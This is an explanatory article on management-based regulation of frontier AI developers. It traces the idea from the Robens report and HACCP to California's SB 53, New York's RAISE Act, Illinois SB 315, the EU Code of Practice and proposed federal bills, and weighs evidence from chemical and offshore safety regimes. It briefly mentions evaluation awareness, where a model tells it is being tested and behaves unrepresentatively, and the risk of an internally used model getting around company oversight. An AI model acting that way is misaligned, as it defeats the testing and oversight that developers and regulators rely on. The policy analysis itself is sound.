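# Mandatory safety objectives and self-assessment cycles for frontier AI developers

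## What a duty to set objectives, assess oneself and review consists of

Mandatory safety objectives and self-assessment cycles are legal duties that require an organisation to state the results it will pursue, choose its own steps towards them, justify those steps in writing, and reconsider both the aims and the steps at intervals. The law requires a plan but leaves most of its content to the organisation. Scholars call this management-based regulation, a term introduced in Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Chemical and meat plants in the United States have operated under such duties since the 1990s, and a Welsh law on future generations places a comparable duty on public bodies.

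Legislators have begun to apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The US state laws define catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified kinds of AI-related event.

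### The five steps

The duty requires an organisation to set an objective, choose steps towards it, justify those steps in writing, publish the justification or submit it to a regulator, and then review everything and repeat the cycle.

A safety objective is a stated result that a frontier developer must pursue, such as keeping the risk of a mass-casualty event below a given level. Nobody can observe that kind of risk directly, so the developer tracks it through a measure, a quantity that stands in for the objective. A target is a value of the measure that the developer must reach or must not cross. The self-assessment is the developer's written argument, supported by evidence, that its steps are enough to meet the objective. Engineers in some hazardous industries write theirs as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The review cycle requires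 the developer to reopen its objectives and self-assessment at fixed intervals and when certain events occur, such as an accident.

One example of such a duty comes from meat processing. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at carcasses and smelling them. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a plant charts its process from the moment the meat arrives, works out where contamination could occur, and picks the points where it can remove or reduce the hazard. For each point the plant sets a limit, lists the checks it will make and how often, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. It keeps records, evaluates whether the plan works, and opens the plan and records to government inspectors. The rules give examples of hazards and responses,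 but the plant chooses its own limits and equipment.

Laws differ in how much of the cycle they require. In Massachusetts, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The firms do not have to carry out their plans, and the public cannot read them. Even so, about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning.

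### One rule in four forms

The risk of someone stealing an AI model's weights shows how this duty differs from other kinds of law. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A legislator who wants to protect the weights could write the rule in any of four forms, shown below with illustrative wording.

| Form of rule | What the developer must do | What an inspector checks |
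|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | Encrypt the weights, keep them on machines with no internet connection, and let no employee copy them alone | Whether the listed protections are in place |
| Measured outcome | Pass a yearly test in which hired attackers try for 30 days to extract the weights and fail | The result of the test |
| Disclosure only | Publish each year a description of the protections and of any known theft | Whether the description is there and is accurate |
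| Objective, self-assessment and review | State which attackers the weights must withstand, choose protections, argue in writing that they are enough, submit the argument, and redo it yearly and after any breach | Whether the argument holds, and whether the developer did what it wrote |

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means a firm uses when it acts, performance-based regulation governs the outcome, and management-based regulation governs the planning that comes before both.

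If the law prescribes specific defences, an inspector can check them against a list. But the list includes only defences the legislator knew about, and a developer that has already met it has little legal incentive to look for better ones. An outcome rule lets the developer choose its method, but works only if the regulator can measure the outcome. Theft of weights is poorly suited to such a rule because a developer might never learn that a skilled thief had copied them. The test with hired attackers is a substitute measure, but a developer can game a substitute, which means improving the measured result without improving what it stands for. For example, it could harden only the systems it expected the testers to try. Tests of a model's own behaviour have a further weakness, evaluation awareness, which means that a model may be able to tell it is being tested and behave unrepresentatively.

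Disclosure is harder to classify, and Coglianese and Lazer classify it by the legislator's purpose. If the legislator only wants to inform the public, disclosure is the goal of the regulation and not a separate type of rule. If the legislator hopes that managers who have to collect the facts will act on them, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based regulation. The full duty goes much further because the firm must also build plans and procedures on what it has found, whereas a developer with bad security could satisfy a pure disclosure rule by describing that security accurately.

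Under the full duty, a regulator has to judge both whether the developer followed its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is sufficient (adequacy). Adequacy needs its own judgment because a developer can comply fully with a framework that commits it to very little.

Regulators often combine the forms. The Department of Agriculture, for example, backs up HACCP with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. It does not rely on those limits alone, partly because plants must sometimes ship meat before the laboratory results come back.

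### From Robens to a test of fit

In Britain the idea came out of an inquiry into accidents at work, by a committee that the government appointed under Lord Robens in 1970. About 1,000 people a year were being killed at work at the time, and about half a million injured. In *Safety and Health at Work*, the Robens committee (1972) found nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of detailed rules beneath them, and concluded that there was "too much law". Some of it was obsolete, such as the 1921 regulations for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. The committee also cited a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents involved a clear breach of regulations. Most came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error, which more regulations would not have fixed.

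The Robens committee concluded that the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It said each firm should assess its problems methodically and use the assessments to set practical objectives and courses of action. To encourage this, it proposed that all but small employers should have to write down their safety policy and show it to employees and inspectors, and that company directors should report accident figures and preventive measures every year. It conceded that bare statistics could mislead, but said that explaining them would bring the subject to the board's attention. A firm would describe its aims and arrangements in the written policy but would not have to argue that they were enough.

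Ministers welcomed the Robens report on 19 July 1972 as a route to "a more self-regulating system" (Hansard, 1972). The report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and to two new bodies, the Health and Safety Commission and the Health and Safety Executive, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. Lawrence Waterman, quoted in the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*, describes the change as "goal setting", in which each employer identifies and manages the risks it generates.

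Three decades later Coglianese and Lazer asked when a regulator should prefer this approach to the alternatives. Their answer depends on how much it costs the government to measure the outcome it cares about, or a good proxy for it, and on how similar the regulated firms are to one another and over time. If outcomes are cheap to measure, a performance rule is workable. If firms work in similar ways with stable technology, the government can prescribe means. Where outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, neither approach works well, and there is a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation. Chemical accidents fit this last case well because they are rare, no laboratory test exists for safe handling, and the US workplace standard on them covers more than 25,000 very different facilities.

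The test identifies where the other forms fail, but it does not show that a planning duty will succeed there. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the conditions that stop a government from prescribing means or measuring outcomes also make it harder for it to recognise good management.

### The argument for applying it to AI

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that AI meets both parts of the test. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and all of these change quickly. The harms are too numerous, or too hard to define or monitor from outside, for uniform outcome rules to work well. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from postal codes. So Coglianese and Crum would have firms document what their systems are for and how they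 could fail, and follow a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which they plan a procedure, carry it out, check the results and correct it. They would still allow some fixed rules on well-understood hazards, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

Much of the variety in their argument comes from the many uses of AI, such as in cars, social media and hiring software. Frontier developers are a far narrower group. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. So few firms cannot vary as much as 25,000 chemical facilities do, and a regulator could read every one of their plans. They clearly meet only one part of the test, change over time. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have identified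 the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computation when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

The public also depends on the large developers to find out what the newest systems can do and what risks they carry. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this reliance disturbing, but expect it to last even if regulation is strict and independent testing expands greatly. Governments are short of technical staff, and some dangers depend on a company's internal practices, such as how it vets employees who could sabotage its systems.

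*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same gap. It recommends that governments begin with broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure"), closely supervise how developers carry them out, urgently build up expertise, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Of the assumptions it lists for this advice, the most important here is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since criticising a security plan takes less knowledge than devising one, but it still takes a good deal. If a regulator cannot tell a sound self-assessment from a weak one, the duty becomes, in practice, only a duty to disclose.

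### What the duty takes on trust

The basic objection is that the duty relies on the knowledge and good faith of the firm it is meant to restrain. Critics raised this objection against Robens. History of OSH notes that some thought the philosophy naïve, and the trade magazine HSM reports that Robert Baldwin, in the book *Rules & Government*, accused the committee of a "distorted" view of rules and enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors would not find, especially one that is expensive to fix. The hazards that only the firm's expertise can reveal are therefore often the easiest for it to hide.

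Coglianese and Lazer also model when a firm will cooperate. Let C be the cost of planning and M the net payoff to the firm from carrying out its plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Left alone, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and it carries out the plan if M is above zero. When both conditions hold, no law is needed. When E(M) is less than C but M is positive, the law need only require planning, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts scheme. When E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the government must enforce both planning and implementation, and they think this is probably the most common case. A frontier developer could easily be in that position, since the remedy for a dangerous finding may be to delay a product.

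Enforcing implementation alone can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, before the cost of planning itself. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a safeguard that helps only the public, and the regulator will make the firm install it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same danger in any AI law that took effect only once a model showed dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to investigate.

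The early evidence on HACCP is mixed. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Yet *Salmonella* in the meat it sampled fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP was introduced. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that the approach can yield good results for environmental protection, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on it.

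Coglianese and Crum accept the objection only where the duty is unsupervised. Firms left to themselves may produce their analyses and plans as a formality, so regulators or third parties have to audit them. To audit an AI developer, they need access to information about how it trained its model and how the model operates.

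## What the law already requires of frontier developers

Three US states and the European Union have enacted parts of this cycle. California was the first state to do so, with *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, followed in the summer of 2026. The state laws share most of their wording.

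In Europe, the AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security that gives these companies a detailed way to comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

| Regime | Who sets the objective | Self-assessment owed, and to whom | Review interval |
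|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer, which picks its own danger thresholds for harms the law defines | To the public: a framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of risk assessments. To the Office of Emergency Services: summaries of risk from internal use | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies |
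| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, as in California | To the public: the same documents. To an office in the Department of Financial Services: internal-use summaries | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer, as in California | To the public: the same documents. To the state's emergency management agency: internal-use summaries | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
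| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, which must define measurable risk tiers and justify them | To the AI Office: a framework, and a report arguing that each model's risks are acceptable. To the public: summaries where necessary | Framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it; full risk assessment before a model goes on the market |

### What the states require

The state laws put most of their duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

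Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. The framework must explain how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

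California law lacks two parts of the full cycle. The Legislature named the harms to prevent but did not require developers to state how much risk of those harms they will accept. A threshold sets when a developer must act but not how safe the result has to be. Developers also do not have to argue that their frameworks are good enough. They must publish a written justification only when they make a material change to the framework, and they have 30 days to do so.

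Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards against biological weapons once a model can guide a trained biologist through every stage of making a known pathogen. It must publish that threshold and keep to it, but it doesn't have to explain why it didn't choose a lower one, such as useful help with any single difficult stage. If it had started with the lower threshold and later moved to the higher one, it would have had to justify the change. The law can therefore require more explanation from a developer whose first framework was cautious than from one whose framework was lax from the start.

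The RAISE Act covers the same list, with small changes that give the regulator more control. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. In California a developer can replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with another reasonable one by writing to the state, but in New York the office must agree to the change. The office can also write rules, and the act suggests that it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Large developers share the cost of running the office.

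Illinois adds two requirements to the California model. Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance.

Under section 99 of the Illinois General Assembly's text, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but section 10 postpones the framework and audit duties until 1 January 2028. Section 18 requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts from the earlier date. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the same dates for the law as a whole and for the framework and audit duties. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported instead that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

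The remaining duties have no separate start date, so they appear to begin with the act in 2027. They include reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, publishing a report with each new frontier model, and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So for a year, Illinois will ask large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework it does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because the same companies will already need a framework for California and New York.

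### What the EU requires

The AI Act covers these requirements briefly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of the most advanced models: evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also notes that developers may show compliance without following the Code of Practice.

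A developer that signs the Code commits to a much fuller cycle than any US state requires. It must first identify the systemic risks of its model, then define tiers of danger for each risk, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why a risk judged acceptable this way really is. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

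Next the developer evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It adds a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities and for safeguards that someone might get around, then compares the result with its criteria. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the main benefit is timing, because companies have to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before a launch is near.

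The developer explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. Under the European Commission's Code, this report must contain a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. This lets it check some of the evidence behind the developer's claims.

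The Code's provisions on theft of model weights are close to the self-assessment form of the rule set out earlier. A developer states which attackers, including insiders, its defences are meant to stop and explains how the defences meet that goal. The Code also lists specific protections, but a developer may use alternatives if they achieve the same aims and it justifies the substitution.

At least every 12 months, the developer must review whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework suits the risks, looking a year ahead. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think its compliance or the framework's adequacy has been undermined, for instance after a near miss involving a similar model at another company.

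### Whether any law requires adequate practices

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, thinks the most important requirement is that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law in force or current proposal requires this. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it.

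ARI is right about the states. SB 53's framework duties mention adequacy only once, in a provision that requires developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards, which leaves the judgment to the developer. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", but the binding sections contain no duty of care.

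The ban on misleading statements, which all three states have, comes closest to setting a standard for how good a framework must be, but as with any disclosure rule, a developer can comply by describing weak safeguards honestly. The Illinois audit does not close this gap, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute, which sets no such standard.

California's approach has a reasonable defence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so it trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies verify what they claim. However, the provisions for verification are limited. The Office of Emergency Services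 receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, but SB 53 itself gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand an unredacted framework.

The EU is a partial exception to ARI's claim because the Code sets standards for the practices themselves. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also use safeguards that are "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand deliberate attack, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

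But each developer writes its own test of acceptable risk and then applies it. The Code sets no ceiling on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty event, and a company can decline to sign. The AI Office has to decide whether a developer's justification is good enough, and it has room to say no. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces a clause stating that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a developer could complete every step and still breach the underlying duty to mitigate systemic risk. ARI's claim is therefore too broad as a statement about all laws, but the strictness of Europe's adequacy requirement will depend on how strictly officials judge the reports.

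### Who is covered

The three states use the same line of 10^26 operations, which counts additions, multiplications and similar steps performed during training. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model's main training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the line. The states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If the developer spent another 2 × 10^25 operations on those, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

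The computation a model uses to answer questions does not count towards the total. The text is less clear about a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The text counts the computation used in the original training run and in later changes to an existing model, but does not mention the computation used to train the larger "teacher" model. A developer could plausibly argue that the small model falls below the threshold even if it has much of the larger model's ability.

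These details became more pressing in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is one of the companies the state laws were written for.

The laws still cover Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above the computation threshold is a frontier developer. But the main duties apply to individual models. The framework, release reports and incident reports all concern the developer's frontier models. For a model below the threshold, however capable, a large developer does not have to publish a risk summary or report incidents to the state, though SB 53 encourages such incident reports. California's whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers from any general-purpose model, regardless of how much computation went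 into it.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. The model in the example would have been covered in the EU before its fine-tuning began. The European Commission still expects the safety chapter to apply to only a small number of companies.

A revenue test creates a different gap, because a new company with billions in investment and almost no sales could train a model well above 10^26 operations without being a large frontier developer. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it would not need a framework. New York first defined large developers by computation, then adopted California's revenue test in the amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

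One good reason to keep a simple threshold is that a company can estimate its computation before training starts, but may discover a model's abilities only afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. With a lower computation threshold, companies could still tell in advance, but outsiders would struggle to check because they rarely know how much computation a developer used. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead attach duties to the company, which would also cover dangerous models that are cheap to train.

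### Proposals to go further

A bill in Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), takes a step in that direction. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but sorts companies by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The well-funded newcomer that state laws miss would fall into the lower tier once its three-year revenue passed $50 million.

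Large developers would have to publish a framework, review it every year and hire an auditor to check their compliance with it. An official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no state currently does. Very large developers would also face an assessment of adequacy by a licensed verifier.

Unlike the state laws, the bill contains a standard for adequacy. Mitigation must be sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If this means comparing expected values, the standard could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion a year in benefits and carried a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $100 billion a year, so the model would pass. The standard also doesn't address who receives the benefits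 and who bears the risk.

This part of the bill weakens ARI's claim that no proposal requires adequacy. How much it does so depends on whether developers must fix the problems verifiers find, since without that duty the bill requires only a review of adequacy. The licensing rules have verifiers propose procedures for prescribing corrective action, and they anticipate that some developers will fail to carry it out.

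The bill is less flexible about coverage. Officials could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but could not lower them, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, as Kaplan's statement suggests is possible.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026: mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators placed inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The first three would extend duties that already exist in some form. The power to block training would be a bigger change, because none of the state laws lets an agency stop a developer from training a model that the agency considers too dangerous.

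The federal government has used less formal means. The White House accord with developers is voluntary, so it creates no enforceable duty. ARI reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a defined procedure to replace it.

Some critics think these plans would protect the companies that propose them. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The revenue and spending tiers partly address this objection by sparing small firms the most expensive duties. But the state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a handful of incumbents largely decide what those are. A newcomer with a different approach to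 safety might have to explain it in terms its competitors wrote.

Others object that the proposals do far too little. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. On this view, asking a company to argue that its system is safe makes sense only if somebody knows what a sound argument would look like. The objection is strongest against the state laws, which let a developer continue after a troubling assessment if its own framework allows it. A regime that forbids developers to proceed without a convincing safety case could in principle have the same effect as a ban on the most dangerous systems, but only if the regulator were willing to reject cases from the largest companies.

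### Legal obstacles in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient towards laws that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. They are much stricter when the government demands an opinion on a disputed subject. A model's release date is clearly a fact, but a developer's view of whether the model could help to cause a mass-casualty event is harder to classify.

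A similar problem arose in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), over a law that made online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it enlisted companies to judge lawful speech for the state. The court indicated that a duty to assess other kinds of risk from a service might be acceptable.

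That distinction helps the frontier laws, which deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are most open to legal challenge on weapons, where the hazard is partly information that a model gives its user. Legislators reduced that risk by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. A law requiring developers to publish a full argument that their safeguards are adequate would carry more legal risk than the present laws, because more of the required text would be judgment. A requirement to send the argument confidentially to a regulator might be easier to defend, though developers would still be compelled to make it.

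Congress could also override the state laws altogether. Federal law preempts state law when Congress says so expressly, when the two conflict, or when federal rules are so complete that they leave no room for the states. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an act of Congress is the more serious threat.

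The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ modestly at present. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York or Illinois. Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow a patchwork of rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. California and New York may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

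ARI would allow preemption of state law only after Congress had passed a strong federal law, and only for the specific functions that the federal law took over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. If Congress displaced the state duties before setting a federal standard, developers could spend years under neither.

A useful self-assessment may reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains and protects its models. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay if it takes them. All three states therefore let developers redact what they publish. Under SB 53, a developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, but does not have to show it to anyone.

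Other regimes let developers withhold information from the public but not from the people checking their compliance. In Illinois, the auditor will see unredacted documents, though the developer may impose security rules. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU law requires the office to keep it confidential.

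## Deciding whether this kind of duty suits the risk

The best evidence on how similar duties have worked comes from factory pollution, which regulators can measure every year. The evidence is weaker for offshore oil, where the accidents that matter most are very rare, and for Welsh public bodies, whose aims are broad and slow to show results. Frontier AI has more in common with these two cases than with factory pollution.

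### Planning rules for toxic chemicals

Massachusetts claims that its planning law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and for an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable law also had better-than-average falls in emissions.

To separate the effect of planning from such trends, a researcher needs plants that did not have to plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found them by using differences in state rules. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The rules made each plant review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear compared changes in releases with and without such rules, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the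 United States.

She compared changes in releases rather than their levels because the states with planning rules already had lower releases before the rules took effect. Suppose a typical plant in a planning state cut its yearly releases from 80,000 pounds to 50,000, while a plant in a state without a rule went from 100,000 to 85,000. The first plant cut 30,000 pounds and the second cut 15,000, so planning accounts for at most 15,000 pounds of the first plant's cut. Comparing only the final levels would attribute 35,000 pounds to planning.

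Plants under planning rules cut their total releases by more than other plants did, and they were more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less pollution. This fits the theory behind the rules, since a manager who has just studied a process is well placed to redesign it.

The evidence has limits. States chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may also have had stricter inspectors or more demanding voters. The figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. They are also in pounds, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

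*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) estimates that a wider group of state programmes cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15%. The programmes included technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, reporting fees and penalties for not reporting, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of mandatory planning. It covers nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, which excludes plants that opened or closed during that period.

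Some of their detailed results help explain when light duties work. Technical advice reduced releases only for chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover. Fees and penalties affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Know-how also spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines. If planning know-how spread the same way, Bennear's comparison would understate the benefit, because plants in states without the rules would have learned from plants that had to plan.

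Research cited in the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), including Bennear's study, suggests that the effect on firms' behaviour is hard to sustain. Planning first draws managers' attention to problems they had ignored, but it is harder to keep them diligent once they have fixed the easy ones. In some firms, the plan becomes extensive paperwork that has little to do with practice, which people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

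### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Accidents are harder to study than emissions. Damage claims in the US chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. Coglianese and Lazer consider this encouraging, but the main federal workplace rule on chemical accidents dates only from 1992, five years into that period. Offshore oil at least allows a comparison between countries.

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* traces how Britain then adopted its safety case regime. Before work starts, the operator must demonstrate to the Health and Safety Executive that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis. The Executive's staff then spend days at a time at the operator's facilities, talking to workers and managers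 and comparing what they do with the plan. Unless there is an immediate danger, the staff discuss remedies with the operator before imposing a penalty.

Norway works in a similar way. Its law places a general duty of "internal control" on employers, who must organise and document their own checks that they meet health and safety requirements. Offshore operators must also satisfy the Petroleum Safety Authority in advance, which places teams of specialists in the operators' onshore control rooms.

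The United States relied on detailed rules requiring several layers of backup equipment. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the industry's worst oil spill. US regulators then also required drilling operations to produce their own risk analyses and safety plans. Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that all three countries had converged on a mixture of liability, detailed rules and planning duties, and that accidents in their own waters had largely driven the changes.

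The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill reported evidence in favour of the European approach. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high among offshore workers in US waters as in European waters. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation.

That comparison is weak evidence about disasters, however. Offshore workers also die in helicopter crashes and during drilling and maintenance, and the National Academies committee warns that reducing these dangers may have little discernible effect on the factors that lead to explosions and capsizings. Regulators from Britain, Norway and Australia told a US hearing that safety cases had made large disasters less likely. According to *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*, a Nicholas School of the Environment post on Bennear's doubts, the regulators relied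 almost entirely on anecdotes and some limited analysis of near misses. In her 2015 review, she concludes that the few available data cast doubt on whether planning duties work better than detailed rules.

The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Suppose safety cases halve the chance of a disaster in a country's waters from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is

0.98^20 ≈ 67% under the old rules, and
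0.99^20 ≈ 82% under the new ones.

Twenty years without a disaster are therefore likely under either regime, and would be little evidence of which one is safer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Regulation of Offshore Oil Drills* (2013) attributes the lack of firm evidence to the same problem, that reductions in an already small risk barely show up in the record of disasters.

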